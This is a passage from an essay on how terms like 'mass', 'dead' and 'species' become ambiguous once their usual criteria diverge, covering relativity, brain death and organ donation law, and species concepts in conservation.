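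Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, offers a more modest defence of definite reference. He grants that nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions help to define its terms, but argues that this imprecision does not normally make the terms' reference indeterminate. The imprecision would be harmless for mass if every reasonable selection of Newton's assumptions led to the same quantity. But mass seems to be an exception, since keeping the assumption about momentum leads to relativistic mass and keeping the one about motion leads to rest mass.

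John Earman and Arthur Fine opposed Field directly in *Against Indeterminacy* (1977). One way to argue for a definite answer starts from the four-dimensional form of relativity, which treats time and space together. In place of the ordinary velocity $\mathbf v$, it uses a *four-velocity* with the components $\gamma c$ and $\gamma\mathbf v$. Multiplying it by rest mass gives

$$m_0(\gamma c,\ \gamma\mathbf v)=(E/c,\ \mathbf p),$$

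whose components are the energy $E$ (divided by $c$) and the momentum $\mathbf p$. The factor $\gamma$ now belongs to the velocity and not to the mass. Momentum is mass times velocity again, the mass is the same for every observer, and rest mass satisfies both of Newton's beliefs.

The argument makes Newton's sentence about mass true by changing the meaning of "velocity". Newton meant distance covered per unit of ordinary time, and with that meaning the sentence is still false of rest mass. Someone therefore has to decide which word's meaning may change. The same problem arose with bleggs, where treating "match" as a basic feature changed which rules were short. The four-dimensional description is surely a better choice than "match", because it simplifies the whole theory and not just one rule. But its advantages became visible only after Einstein, so they are weak evidence about what anyone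 meant in 1687.

Kitcher (1982) argues that what a word refers to can change from one use to the next. His best-known example is "dephlogisticated air", the chemist Joseph Priestley's name for oxygen. Priestley thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't exist. He was referring to oxygen when he used the name for the gas he had just breathed, but to nothing when he used it for whatever remains once phlogiston has left the air. Similarly, "mass" might have referred to relativistic mass when a Newtonian calculated a cannonball's momentum, and to rest mass when a Newtonian said that a standard kilogram had survived its journey unaltered.

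Sorting the uses is difficult. Priestley could not have said which of his remarks were about oxygen, so the sorting relies on knowledge the speaker lacked. It also fails when someone uses both beliefs in one calculation, as Newtonians did whenever they calculated a change of momentum while holding mass fixed. But the approach has an advantage when applied to a goal, because the occasion may show what the goal was for. If the owner of the vessel was worried about leaks, the summed rest mass of the molecules is clearly the better reading, and warming the water does not violate the goal. Her worry is evidence of her purpose and has little to do with the word "mass", much as the evidence in *Olmstead* concerned why anyone had wanted the rule.

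### How physicists settled on rest mass

Particle physicists now almost always use "mass" to mean rest mass, and Lev Okun campaigned for everyone else to do the same. Okun (1989) wrote in *The Concept of Mass* that relativity has only one mass, "the Newtonian mass", which does not vary with velocity. Taken literally, this is a claim to have discovered that Newton's word referred to rest mass and that people who spoke of relativistic mass were mistaken.

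The history fits that description poorly. Okun explains that physicists in the first half of the twentieth century could justify relativistic mass by a wish to preserve the Newtonian roles of mass, above all as a measure of inertia. They also wanted the mass of a system of free particles to remain the sum of the particles' masses. Their choice therefore also preserved parts of Newton's concept, but different parts. Einstein wavered until 1921 between $E_0=mc^2$, which relates rest mass to the energy of a body at rest, and $E=mc^2$, which requires relativistic mass if the body is moving. *On the Abuse and Use of Relativistic Mass* quotes his later statement that it is better to introduce no mass other than rest mass.

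Rest mass didn't inherit all the other properties of Newton's mass either. In *Photons, Clocks, Gravity and the Concept of Mass*, Okun writes that mass in relativity isn't a measure of inertia or of the amount of matter, and that the masses of moving bodies aren't additive. Newton had defined mass as the quantity of matter. Calling rest mass "the Newtonian mass" therefore means giving more weight to its independence of motion than to Newton's own definition.

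No experiment could have settled the matter, because the two vocabularies give the same predictions. A physicist who calls $\gamma m_0$ the mass and one who calls it the energy divided by $c^2$ expect the same electron to follow the same path. *Learning and teaching Einstein's Theory of Special Relativity* describes the debate as often more semantic than physical. The confusion could therefore last a long time without doing much damage. *On the Use of Relativistic Mass in Various Published Works* cites a textbook whose fourth edition states that a particle's mass is independent of its motion and, two pages later, that mass varies with speed. In *The Concept of Mass in the Einstein Year*, Okun was still complaining of a "pedagogical virus" that showed no signs of decline.

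Physicists seem to have chosen a successor to Newtonian mass. They had good reasons to choose rest mass, since it is the same for all observers, fits the four-dimensional theory and avoids having separate masses for different directions of push. These are reasons for adopting this usage, but they don't show that Newtonians already used "mass" that way. Someone who inherits the instruction about the vessel and looks up "mass" in a modern textbook will learn the textbook's convention, which may not match what the instruction's author wanted. Even under that convention, she must choose between the summed rest mass of the molecules and the rest mass of the water as a whole.

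## Death: when heart, lungs and brain stopped failing together

The confusion over "mass" did little damage, because physicists who used the word differently still predicted the same results. Disagreement about whether a patient is dead is more serious, because a surgeon may be about to remove the patient's heart. Transplant surgeons follow the *dead donor rule*, which forbids them to take vital organs from a living person. The word "dead" in that rule dates from a time when the heart, lungs and brain failed together, so nobody had to decide which organ's failure counted as death.

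That time lasted until the 1950s because the heart, lungs and brain could not outlive one another for long. The heart has its own pacemaker and can beat without the brain, but it needs oxygen. Breathing depends on the brainstem, the lowest part of the brain, which sends the signal for every breath. When the brainstem fails, breathing stops and the heart follows within minutes. When the heart fails first, the patient loses consciousness within seconds, and the brain damage soon becomes permanent. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) explains that without technology, the failure of either the brain or the heart and lungs always led to the failure of the other. An hour later, checking for a pulse, for breath or for a response gave the same answer. People in the eighteenth century worried that a doctor would miss a faint pulse and they would be buried alive, but nobody worried that a person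 with a strong pulse might be dead.

A mechanical ventilator pushes air into the lungs without any signal from the brainstem, so the heart and kidneys can keep working in a patient whose brain has stopped. In 1959 the French neurologists Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described patients in this condition and called it *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma. Doctors now had both the ability to keep patients in this state and a new distinction to describe it.

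### Two criteria joined by "or"

In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School, chaired by the anaesthetist Henry Beecher, proposed that doctors treat irreversible coma as death. The patient had to show no brainstem reflexes, no breathing without a ventilator and no electrical activity in the brain. The committee gave practical reasons. These patients were a burden on their families and on hospitals short of beds, and the old criteria caused controversy over organs for transplant. There was also no accepted way to take a living comatose patient off a ventilator, and classifying the patient as dead removed this difficulty. *In re Quinlan*, the court ruling that let a family make that decision, came only in 1976.

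That May, surgeons at the Medical College of Virginia had removed the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had suffered a brain haemorrhage after a fall. He had been in the hospital for about twenty hours, and his family had not consented. They sued for wrongful death and lost in 1972, because the court accepted that the state of his brain meant he had died before the operation. According to Clinton, no American court had accepted that before.

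Kansas passed the first statute defining death in 1970, at the request of a transplant programme. It offered two alternative definitions, one based on the heart and lungs and one on the brain. The legal scholars Alexander Capron and Leon Kass objected that this suggested two kinds of death, and perhaps a special one for organ donors. They wanted doctors to use the brain criterion only where a machine had made the pulse useless as a sign of life. The American Bar Association proposed using the brain alone, which was impractical because doctors declare most deaths by checking the heart. By 1980 state laws differed so much that a patient could be legally dead in one state and alive in another.

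The Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1980, which a presidential commission endorsed the following year, replaced most of this patchwork. Under the act, a person is dead after either "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or irreversible cessation of "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Thirty-seven states adopted it, and the others have similar rules. The drafters left open how the two criteria relate because they thought that taking a philosophical position would lose them support.

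The law settled what to do about a patient with a beating heart and no brain function. But it left "irreversible" and "all functions" undefined, and those terms caused most of the later trouble. In 1982 the neurologist James Bernat, with Charles Culver and Bernard Gert, warned that a standard of death must be "adequate in all cases, not merely the overwhelming number". They proposed a statute that defined all death as death of the brain and treated a stopped heart as evidence of it.

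### Which functions of the brain count

British doctors can diagnose death by testing the brainstem, without showing that the rest of the brain is electrically silent. They reason that the brainstem both drives breathing and keeps the higher brain awake, so without it a patient can never again breathe unaided or be conscious, even if the cortex is still active. The United Kingdom has no statutory definition of death, but its courts have accepted these criteria, which the medical royal colleges issued in 1976 and declared sufficient for death in 1979.

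The British and American standards usually give the same result, because a swelling brain crushes the brainstem last. They give different results when a stroke destroys the brainstem directly and some activity continues in the cortex above it. Such a patient counts as dead under the British standard but alive under the wording of the American act.

The philosopher Robert Veatch wanted to go further and count patients as dead once they had permanently lost consciousness, even if they could still breathe, because he considered consciousness essential to being human. Richard Roelofs, another philosopher, replied that nobody doubts that a frog survives the loss of its higher brain, and he saw no reason to treat humans differently. Elizabeth Linehan objected that nobody can be sure consciousness has gone while part of the brain still works, and that treating a living person as a corpse is worse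 than treating a corpse as a living person. Her caution looks sensible now, because in 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported that brain recordings showed about a quarter of brain-injured patients with no visible response to commands were following them.

Even the act's stricter wording, "all functions", doesn't match what American doctors test. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, controls a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water. According to The Hastings Center, about half of patients diagnosed as brain dead still regulate their urine this way. No country requires a test for such hormones, according to an article in Scientific American. These patients are alive under a literal reading of the act, but dead under the accepted medical standards that the act also requires doctors to follow.

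| Patient | Circulatory criterion | Whole brain, read literally | British standard | Veatch's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart stopped yesterday, nobody intervened | dead | dead | dead | dead |
| On a ventilator, no brain function at all | alive | dead | dead | dead |
| On a ventilator, only the hypothalamus works | alive | alive | dead | dead |
| On a ventilator, brainstem destroyed, cortex partly active | alive | alive | dead | disputed |
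| Breathing unaided, consciousness gone for good | alive | alive | alive | dead |

The first patient is the only one on whom all four interpretations agree. Apart from the occasional patient like the last, a doctor in 1900 could have met only that first kind for more than a few minutes.

The argument that the hypothalamus is a technicality, because it has nothing to do with being awake or breathing, works for the British standard but works badly for the American one. The usual case for the American whole-brain criterion was that the brain keeps the body working as a unit. Regulating salt and water is a clear example of that, and a better one than the pupils' reaction to light, which doctors do test.

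### The revision that stopped

The Uniform Law Commission, which had drafted the act, began trying to revise it in 2020. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* describes the rival proposals. Ariane Lewis and colleagues proposed letting doctors declare death even if hormonal function continued, in line with neurologists' guidelines. Adam Omelianchuk and colleagues preferred a definition close to the British one, based on permanent loss of breathing, brainstem reflexes and the capacity for consciousness. Other physicians wanted to abandon the concept of brain death.

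In 2023 the commission considered wording that combined permanent coma with permanent loss of breathing and of brainstem reflexes. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (2023) called this a "travesty of law and common sense", arguing that anyone in a coma has brain activity and is alive. More than a hundred experts took part, and Scientific American reports wide support for some revision. But any revision required choosing between interpretations that were all compatible with the 1980 wording. That autumn the commission paused the work indefinitely because it doubted that enough states would adopt the result.

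The act has not been amended. Clinton thinks it will eventually have to be revised, and that the revision will need a firmer philosophical commitment than the drafters were willing to make. Since 2023, most of the debate has moved from the brain criterion to the circulatory one, which had seemed less open to dispute.

### Pig brains four hours after slaughter

Both criteria require that the loss of function be irreversible. In 1979 the neonatologist Paul Byrne and two co-authors argued that a brain can stop working without being destroyed, and that loss of function alone cannot prove the function will never return. The presidential commission answered that doctors had never waited for the heart to be destroyed before declaring death because it had stopped. That was a fair reply, and for forty years Byrne's distinction had little experimental support.

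Zvonimir Vrselja, Nenad Sestan and colleagues at Yale published an experiment on the brains of 32 pigs from a slaughterhouse. Starting four hours after the pigs died, the team pumped a blood substitute through the brains' arteries for six hours. Fluid reached the smallest vessels again, and the vessels widened in response to a drug. Cells consumed oxygen and sugar, immune cells reacted to a bacterial toxin, and neurons in slices of the tissue could still fire. Untreated brains decayed over the same period. The team found no organised electrical activity across the whole brain, and described the treated brains as cellularly active rather than living.

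The experiment showed that brain cells can work even when the brain as a whole does not. Most doctors had assumed that a few hours without blood ended both cell function and brain function. A human brain in the same condition would still fail every bedside test, so no patient whom doctors had counted as dead would now count as alive. The experiment does not show whether organised activity could have come back, because the fluid contained a drug that dampens nerve signals. The team kept anaesthetic ready in case any such activity appeared.

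It does weaken the inference from a stopped heart to a brain that cannot recover. Bernat's proposal relies on that inference to use the pulse as evidence about the brain, and transplant teams rely on it after waiting minutes rather than hours.

### Restarting the circulation

Many organ donors have a hopeless brain injury but are not brain dead. Their families agree to withdraw life support, and the heart stops. Doctors then normally wait five minutes before declaring death, according to Medscape's *Does New Heart Transplant Method Challenge Definition of Death?* But a heart that stopped five minutes ago can often beat again, and surgeons have restarted and transplanted such hearts since 2014.

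Defenders of donation after circulatory death take "irreversible" to mean "permanent", which means that the circulation will not resume by itself and nobody will restart it. Before modern resuscitation, the two words covered the same cases because nobody could restart a heart that didn't recover by itself. European transplant specialists now prefer "permanent", according to *Barriers and solutions for introducing donation after circulatory death (DCD) in Japan*.

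A newer technique, *normothermic regional perfusion*, makes even that reading difficult. After declaring death, surgeons block the blood vessels to the head and pump warm, oxygenated blood through the organs while they are still in the donor's body. The heart may start beating again. The American College of Physicians concluded that the finding of irreversibility "was apparently inaccurate since circulation is restored" (quoted in Deseret News, *Innovative organ recovery practice is at the heart of medical ethics debate*, 2024). The college accepts that the patient is dead by the end, but only because the surgeons' actions caused brain death.

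Supporters answer that only circulation to the brain matters. One public comment in *Ethical Analysis of Normothermic Regional Perfusion*, from HRSA, the US agency that oversees transplants, recommends a single standard, under which a person is dead once blood has permanently stopped reaching the brain. By that standard, the technique is consistent with the dead donor rule as long as the blocked vessels stay blocked. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American organ system, has verified a few cases in which the vessels did not stay blocked. OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025) describes these cases as extremely rare and lists failed clamps and unusual anatomy among the possible causes.

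The network's president later repeated and refined the recommendations in the 2025 safety notice, advising surgeons to also cut the vessels so that stray blood drains away, and not to give donors paralysing drugs, which could hide movement. If a donor shows signs of life, HRSA's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion* tells the team to return the donor immediately to the doctors who had been caring for them. That instruction is surely right, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the donor's death was already irreversible.

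The network's board approved the first national policy for the procedure on November 6, 2026, effective December 6. It includes cutting the vessels. In NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026), the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross says that surgeons are taking organs from people "who are no longer dead". Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at the federal agency, replies that the procedure saves lives and is safe if surgeons do it properly. His reply doesn't address her objection, because even a safe procedure would restart the circulation whose loss was the ground for declaring death.

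### Two percent of deaths and half of the donors

Most doctors seldom meet a patient on whom the circulatory and brain criteria for death disagree. Ali Seifi and colleagues, using a national sample of US hospital records from 2012 to 2016, found that brain death accounted for about 2 percent of deaths in hospital, so the two criteria agree on roughly 98 percent of them. The share is higher in children's intensive care, where *Epidemiology of Brain Death in Pediatric Intensive Care Units* reports that brain death accounted for 20.7 percent of 15,344 deaths.

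Brain-dead patients make up about 2 percent of hospital deaths but about half of American deceased organ donors. HRSA's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP)* reports that donors after circulatory death made up 49.2 percent of American deceased donors in 2025. The remaining 50.8 percent, about 8,300 people, were brain dead, down from 63.9 percent in 2023. A brain-dead patient is therefore about fifty times as likely to become a donor as anyone else who dies in hospital, though this ratio is rough because the hospital and donor percentages come from different years. Brain-dead donors probably supply more than half of the organs, since surgeons use fewer hearts and intestines from donors whose circulation stopped.

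The search for usable organs leads to disputed cases because organs stay healthy only while blood flows through them, and surgeons may take them only from the dead. When heart and brain failed together, no patient could meet both conditions for long. A patient with a dead brain and a beating heart meets both because the heart and brain criteria for death disagree. Regional perfusion creates more such cases by restoring blood flow after a declaration of death.

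If doctors had to show that the hypothalamus had stopped working, and if donors keep this function as often as other brain-dead patients do, about 4,100 donors a year would no longer qualify, a quarter of all deceased donors. The roughly 8,000 donors after circulatory death qualify only if "irreversible" means "permanent". So nearly every deceased donor is alive under some interpretation of death that somebody seriously defends, although deceased donors are only about half a percent of the Americans who die each year.

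So much depends on the word "dead" because of the dead donor rule. Families can now refuse treatment for a living patient, so switching off a ventilator no longer requires a declaration of death, and the Harvard committee's concern about beds has largely lapsed. Robert Truog and Franklin Miller argued in 2008 that organ donation should rest on consent and a hopeless prognosis instead of the dead donor rule. If hospitals followed them, the criteria would still conflict for just as many patients, but far fewer decisions would depend on whether a patient counted as dead.

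### A discovery or a decision

Bernat and his co-authors thought that death had always been the loss of the brain's ability to make the body function as a whole, and that the ventilator had revealed that a stopped heart was only a reliable sign of it. Their best evidence is that a beheaded man is dead even if his heart beats for a few more minutes, while a patient with an artificial heart can be awake and talking.

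The weak point is the claim about integration. *The Enigma of Brain Death* says the revision failed because the commissioners discovered that biological life can continue for years after the diagnosis. The best-known example is Jahi McMath, a thirteen-year-old whom doctors in California declared brain dead in 2013. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where, as *An Investigation into the Public’s Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death* explains, people with a religious objection can insist on the circulatory criterion. Her body grew and went through puberty before she died there in 2018, and she has a death certificate from each state.

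A later presidential council kept the brain criterion but gave a new reason for it in 2008. It argued that a living thing must actively obtain what it needs from its surroundings, and that a patient who has lost both consciousness and the drive to breathe no longer does so. That may be a good reason to adopt the criterion. But the council kept the conclusion after the old reason had failed, which makes it harder to believe that anyone had discovered the conclusion through the old reason.

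Cases like McMath's favour defenders of the circulatory criterion, such as Byrne, because a body that grows, heals and fights infection is alive by most ordinary biological tests. Their view also stays close to what doctors checked for centuries. But a pump could in principle keep blood moving through a headless body, which the criterion would then count as alive. Anyone who calls that body dead is giving the brain a special status. Defenders must also choose between "irreversible" and "permanent" loss of circulation, so returning to the older criterion does not restore the old agreement.

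Roelofs separated the question of whether brain death is a kind of death from whether doctors should treat it as one. The Harvard committee's reasons concern only the second question, and they fit best with the view that doctors and legislators chose to count brain death as death for a purpose. Some legal scholars therefore call brain death a useful legal fiction. *Thoracoabdominal normothermic regional perfusion* takes the same approach to the newer technique and argues that if the act forbids a morally permissible and beneficial procedure, legislators should change the act. But the dead donor rule exists to protect patients from other people's need for their organs, and it protects them less if that need helps decide who counts as dead. This danger was part of what worried Capron and Kass about the Kansas statute.

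Asking what the rule is for helps more than asking what "dead" used to mean, but doesn't settle everything. If the rule is meant to spare patients suffering, the British standard seems sufficient, because someone who can never be conscious again cannot suffer. If it is meant to stop surgeons from killing, we first have to know whether a patient like McMath could still be killed.

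## Species: what a conservation law protects after genetics

Laws such as the US Endangered Species Act of 1973 are meant to stop species from dying out, but biologists often disagree about how many species there are. A single patient's death doesn't raise this problem, because everybody can see who the patient is. Nobody needed a definition of "species" to recognize the whooping crane, an early entry on the American list, as one. Whooping cranes don't mate with herons, don't look like them and have had separate ancestors for many millions of years.

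### Interbreeding and ancestry

Frankham, Ballou and colleagues count about 26 definitions of a species in *Implications of different species concepts for conserving biodiversity* (2012). Two dominate arguments about conservation. Under the *biological species concept*, a species is a set of populations that interbreed, or would if they met, and that don't normally interbreed with outsiders. The ornithologist Ernst Mayr gave this concept its best-known wording in 1942, and *New perspectives on the nature of species* describes it as firmly entrenched in most textbooks. Under the *phylogenetic species concept*, a species is the smallest group that shares a line of descent and that a biologist can tell apart from every other group, even by a single inherited trait.

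The two definitions usually agree about animals that live side by side. If two populations in the same forest interbreed freely, they keep exchanging genes, so no trait stays unique to one of them for long. If they don't interbreed, differences build up until a biologist can tell them apart. Interbreeding and ancestry therefore go together, much as colour and shape did in the rubes.

Nobody can observe whether animals isolated on an island would mate with their mainland relatives, so biologists who use Mayr's concept have to guess by comparing the two populations with similar pairs of species that do live together. Meanwhile, the island animals can soon differ from their relatives in ways that have no effect on whether they could breed together. In a small population, a gene variant can spread to every animal or vanish by chance because few parents breed, a process called *genetic drift*.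 An idealised population of 25 breeding animals loses 2 percent of its remaining genetic variation each generation, or about 64 percent of the original variation after fifty generations.

Comparing DNA makes such differences easy to find. Suppose two isolated populations consistently differ at one site in 10,000, and the sites vary independently. A biologist who compares 100 sites has a 1 percent chance of finding a difference. One who compares 10,000 has a 63 percent chance, and one who compares 100,000 is almost certain to find one. The animals are the same in each case, but the biologist with the most data is the most likely to call them two species. Requiring more than one difference would help, but somebody would have to choose how many. Microbiologists chose a threshold that puts bacteria in one species if their DNA overlaps by at least 70 percent, a rule that would also put chimpanzees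 and humans in one species.

### More species with the same number of animals

*The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies* (Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues, 2004) uses published surveys to compare how taxonomists classified the same groups of organisms under a phylogenetic concept and under other concepts. Taxonomists using the phylogenetic concept recognised 48 percent more species, with smaller populations and ranges. The populations are smaller mostly because the same organisms are divided among more species. Dividing the animals in 100 species among 148 makes the average population about a third smaller without any animal dying.

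The 48 percent figure is probably too high for living things in general, because taxonomists are more likely to re-examine a group that seems to contain several hidden species than one that plainly doesn't.

Splitting a species also changes which species count as threatened, because each new species has a smaller population. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) publishes the Red List, the standard register of extinction risk, and lists any species with fewer than 1,000 mature individuals as at least Vulnerable. Suppose four isolated ponds each hold 750 adult frogs. If the frogs are all one species, their total of 3,000 is above the threshold, but if each pond has its own species, all four are listed as at least Vulnerable. Agapow and colleagues estimated that recovering every species then on the US endangered list would cost about $4.6 billion, and that adopting the phylogenetic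 concept throughout could raise this to $7.6 billion.

In 2004 Nick Isaac, James Mallet and Georgina Mace used the term *taxonomic inflation* for the growth of species lists through promoting known subspecies to species rather than discovering new ones. Garnett and Christidis, in *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes* (2007), worried that inflation would reduce public support for conservation. Voters and legislators pay to save species because they think species are objective units. If biologists seem to create more species to attract money, the public could see this as "a form of scientific dishonesty". Two ornithologists had already claimed that colleagues divided the albatrosses into more species mainly to get them legal protection. Each change also requires officials to revise schedules, regulations and maps, using money that could have been spent on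 protecting the animals.

Some species lists grow without being inflated. Garnett and Christidis point out that biologists had used conventional methods to identify most of the amphibian species they were adding at the time.

### Rescue or hybridisation

The choice of definition matters most when interbreeding could save two small populations. Inbred animals have fewer healthy young, and bringing in unrelated mates, known as *genetic rescue*, can reverse the decline. Whiteley (2015) describes it as potentially one of the most powerful ways to conserve small populations, but says that managers rarely use it. Frankham and colleagues explain that genetic drift makes small, isolated populations distinct, so the phylogenetic concept can classify each one as a separate species. Rescuing one then means crossing two species, which the law may forbid.

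The Florida panther shows what is at stake, although it was managed as a subspecies of puma and not a separate species. By the early 1990s only 20 to 30 were left. Many had heart defects, and males often had undescended testicles. Most had a kinked tail and a whorl of hair on the back, which are rare in other pumas. These marks helped people recognise a Florida panther but were probably effects of inbreeding. In 1995 wildlife managers released eight female pumas from Texas. The population roughly tripled over the next twelve years.

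Highway underpasses and newly protected land helped, as did the Texas pumas. But the ecologist Stuart Pimm and two co-authors found in 2006 that kittens of mixed descent were about three times as likely as purebred ones to reach adulthood.

If taxonomists had classed the Florida panther as a separate species, which a loose reading of the phylogenetic species concept might allow, the same decisions would have looked quite different.

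| Choice | If all pumas are one species | If the Florida panther is its own species |
|---|---|---|
| Build underpasses so that cars kill fewer panthers | helps the species | helps the species |
| Bring in pumas from Texas | rescues a population | hybridises a species |
| Leave the last panthers to inbreed and die out | loses one population of a common animal | loses a species |

The two interpretations agree about the underpasses but disagree about the cross and about how bad it would be to do nothing. Someone who values the Florida line for its own sake might still accept the cross as a last resort, since inbreeding would probably have ended the pure line anyway. The disagreement is sharper when a population is small but not yet failing, which is also when a rescue would be easiest.

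To settle the matter, Frankham and colleagues would treat populations that live apart as separate species only if hardly any genes pass between them and there is evidence, or good reason to predict, that their mixed offspring do badly. This definition fits the goal of keeping populations healthy and able to evolve. It is unlikely to persuade people who want to preserve each distinct line, because they can see even a healthy mixture as a loss.

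Crossing carries risks. ConservationBytes' *Avoiding genetic rescue not justified on genetic grounds* reports that, by Frankham's analysis, harm is more likely when the parents belong to different species, have adapted to different habitats, have consistently different chromosomes, or come from populations that have exchanged no genes for more than 500 years. Whether the first condition holds may depend on the disputed definition of a species, but the other three can still guide a decision. Pumas ranged continuously between Texas and Florida until the nineteenth century, so the two populations had been separated for far less than 500 years.

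Sometimes conservationists treat interbreeding itself as the threat. The bontebok, a South African antelope, interbreeds with the blesbok, another subspecies of the same species. Humane World for Animals cites South Africa's Red List, which describes hybridisation as a significant threat to both. Mayr's definition alone gives no reason to object, because the species survives when its subspecies interbreed. The objection makes sense if the aim is to keep the two subspecies distinct.

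### Laws that avoid the dispute

Legislators have mostly declined to choose a definition. Garnett and Christidis compared the wording of international conventions and national laws and found that most explicitly cover subspecies and populations. The US Act counts any subspecies as a "species", along with any distinct population of a vertebrate, so the Florida panther has full protection even though it ranks below a species. Australia's act accepts groups that interbreed to produce fertile offspring *or* share characteristics from a common gene pool, joining two criteria with "or" much as the American definition of death did.

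Promoting a subspecies to a species often changes little in law, because subspecies can already be protected. This weakens both the complaint about taxonomic inflation and the case for finer definitions. Between 1992 and 1999, a third of Australia's spending on threatened birds went to subspecies whose species were not threatened. In the north-western United States, protecting one subspecies of spotted owl severely disrupted the timber industry.

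The wording of the law doesn't help everywhere. An isolated population of beetles can't qualify under the US Act unless it is at least a subspecies, because the clause on populations covers only vertebrates. In poorer countries, the Red List may be the only assessment. BirdLife International, which assesses birds for the Red List, had not assessed subspecies by 2007, mainly for lack of resources. A distinctive bird on a Philippine island might therefore get no attention until somebody classifies it as a species. This seems a better argument for dividing species more finely than any based on the wording of the law. But the newly recognized species would need help from a system that was already short of money. A third of threatened bird species received no conservation action between 2000 and 2004.

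Broad legal wording protects a Florida panther from hunters whatever its taxonomic rank, but it also leaves open whether panthers with Texas grandparents are still the animals that the law protects. Until December 1990, government lawyers read the Act as excluding hybrids, even those between subspecies. If they had not withdrawn that opinion, successfully rescuing the panthers through crossbreeding could have ended their legal protection.

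### Four giraffes and two African elephants

In August 2025 IUCN's giraffe specialists replaced one species containing nine subspecies with four species, the northern, reticulated, Masai and southern giraffes. IUCN's *An Evaluation of the Taxonomic Status of Giraffe (Giraffa spp.)* describes a method that looks for agreement among several lines of evidence, including genetics, anatomy and geography. Giraffes from different groups have produced young together in zoos, so the decision didn't rest on an inability to interbreed.

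TRT World's *Africa’s giraffes aren’t all the same* gives estimates of about 7,000 northern, 21,000 reticulated, 44,000 Masai and 69,000 southern giraffes. If every northern giraffe died, the total would fall by only 5 percent. Giraffes counted as one species would be in little more danger than before, but under the new list a species would be extinct. Michael Brown, who led the assessment, says that treating giraffes as one species "muddies the narrative", because each species has its own numbers, threats and needs. Pimm, who had documented the success of the panther cross, calls the change "long overdue". His positions are consistent, because one can want northern giraffes counted separately and still be willing to cross two failing populations of them.

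Brown's reasoning supports counting the groups separately, which can be done without calling them species. The IUCN had already assessed several giraffe subspecies separately in 2018. Raising them to species mostly makes the results harder to overlook, because governments and the press pay more attention to species than to subspecies.

Splitting a species can also make some of its animals look safer. Giraffes had been rated Vulnerable as a single species since 2016. Zimmer (2025) reported preliminary data suggesting that three of the four new species are threatened. The fourth, presumably the southern giraffe, would no longer be rated Vulnerable. In late 2025, southern African governments asked the parties to CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered species, to end controls on giraffes in eight countries. Born Free USA's *Celebrating Historic Wins for Wildlife at CITES CoP20*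 (2025) reports that the proposal failed. The proposal didn't depend on the new taxonomy, because CITES already lets its parties treat a geographically separate population as a species.

The classification of African elephants changed earlier. *African forest and savannah elephants treated as separate species* announced that IUCN's elephant specialists would recognise two species, and in 2021 the Red List rated the forest elephant Critically Endangered and the savannah elephant Endangered. The combined species had been rated Vulnerable. The split alone doesn't explain why both new ratings were worse, because the new assessments also used newer data on poaching and habitat loss.

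CITES had listed all African elephants under the savannah elephant's scientific name, *Loxodonta africana*. The elephants of most countries were on Appendix I, which bans nearly all commercial trade, while those of Botswana, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe were on the less strict Appendix II. Recognising the forest elephant as a second species raised the question of how the treaty now covered it. CITES's *Taxonomy and nomenclature of African elephants (Loxodonta spp.)* (2025) sets out the tests for treating such a change as only a change of name. Officials must ask whether it would alter the scope of protection or bring in additional species, and whether it would keep the original intent of the listing. The treaty's secretariat concluded that the elephant change passed.

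According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 2 December 2025* (2025), a committee of the parties agreed that day to put the whole genus on Appendix I, except for the savannah elephants of those four countries. Both halves of the old species thus kept their previous treatment, in line with the rule of giving every part of a divided state its old score. The rule works well here because the old listing plainly covered every African elephant. A listing by genus also suits the hybrids found where the two species meet. One rival wording would have moved every elephant in the four countries to Appendix II, whatever its species, but this would have made no practical difference because forest elephants don't live there.

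The new distinction does matter for paperwork. Permits must now name the species, and exporting countries must judge separately whether trade would harm each one. Ivory from the two species is hard to tell apart, so the secretariat proposed leaving the rules for reporting most seizures unchanged.

### When taxonomists merge species again

Most revisions add species, but some remove them. Connor Burgin and colleagues compared the 2018 world list of mammals with the standard list of 2005. Taxonomists had added 1,251 species, of which 720 came from dividing known species and 531 were newly described. They had also merged at least 172 species into others, about one merger for every four divisions. Some of those mergers undid old classifications rather than recent ones, so the ratio doesn't measure how often new divisions are reversed.

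Coates (2018) points out that populations that have begun to separate often merge again when their ranges reconnect. So when taxonomists merge two species on a list, the earlier split may have been a mistake, or the populations may have merged since.

Many lists divided redpolls, which are small northern finches, into two or three species that differ in colour and bill shape. In 2021 Erik Funk and colleagues traced those differences largely to one long stretch of DNA that some birds carry in reversed order. The rest of the genome hardly differed, and birds with different versions of that stretch mated with each other. The American Ornithological Society merged the redpolls into one species in 2024. On this evidence redpolls have neither a barrier to breeding nor separate lines of descent, so the two definitions agree again, and in this case learning more has enlarged the agreement region.

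In June 2025 a group of ornithologists published AviList, a world list of 11,131 bird species meant to replace several competing lists. That year's Red List covered 11,185, according to Down To Earth's *SOE 2026*. The two lists may disagree about many more than 54 species, because a split made only in one list can offset a split made only in the other. At the CITES meeting in December, the United States suggested referring to AviList when the treaty updates its standard names for birds. A shared list would let officials in different countries count the same species, even if biologists still disagreed about why those groups of birds qualify as species.

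Taxonomists have merged the puma's subspecies, as they did the redpolls. They once recognised 32. In 2000 Melanie Culver and colleagues compared puma DNA and proposed six, with all North American pumas in one. IUCN's cat specialists reduced the number to two in 2017. Under both schemes, the Florida panther and the Texas puma belong to the same subspecies, so the 1995 cross between them was not a hybridisation of two subspecies. The managers who released the eight Texas females had to decide without that result, and US law still lists the Florida panther as a separate subspecies.

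## Happiness: measures that agree on ordinary lives and part at the extremes

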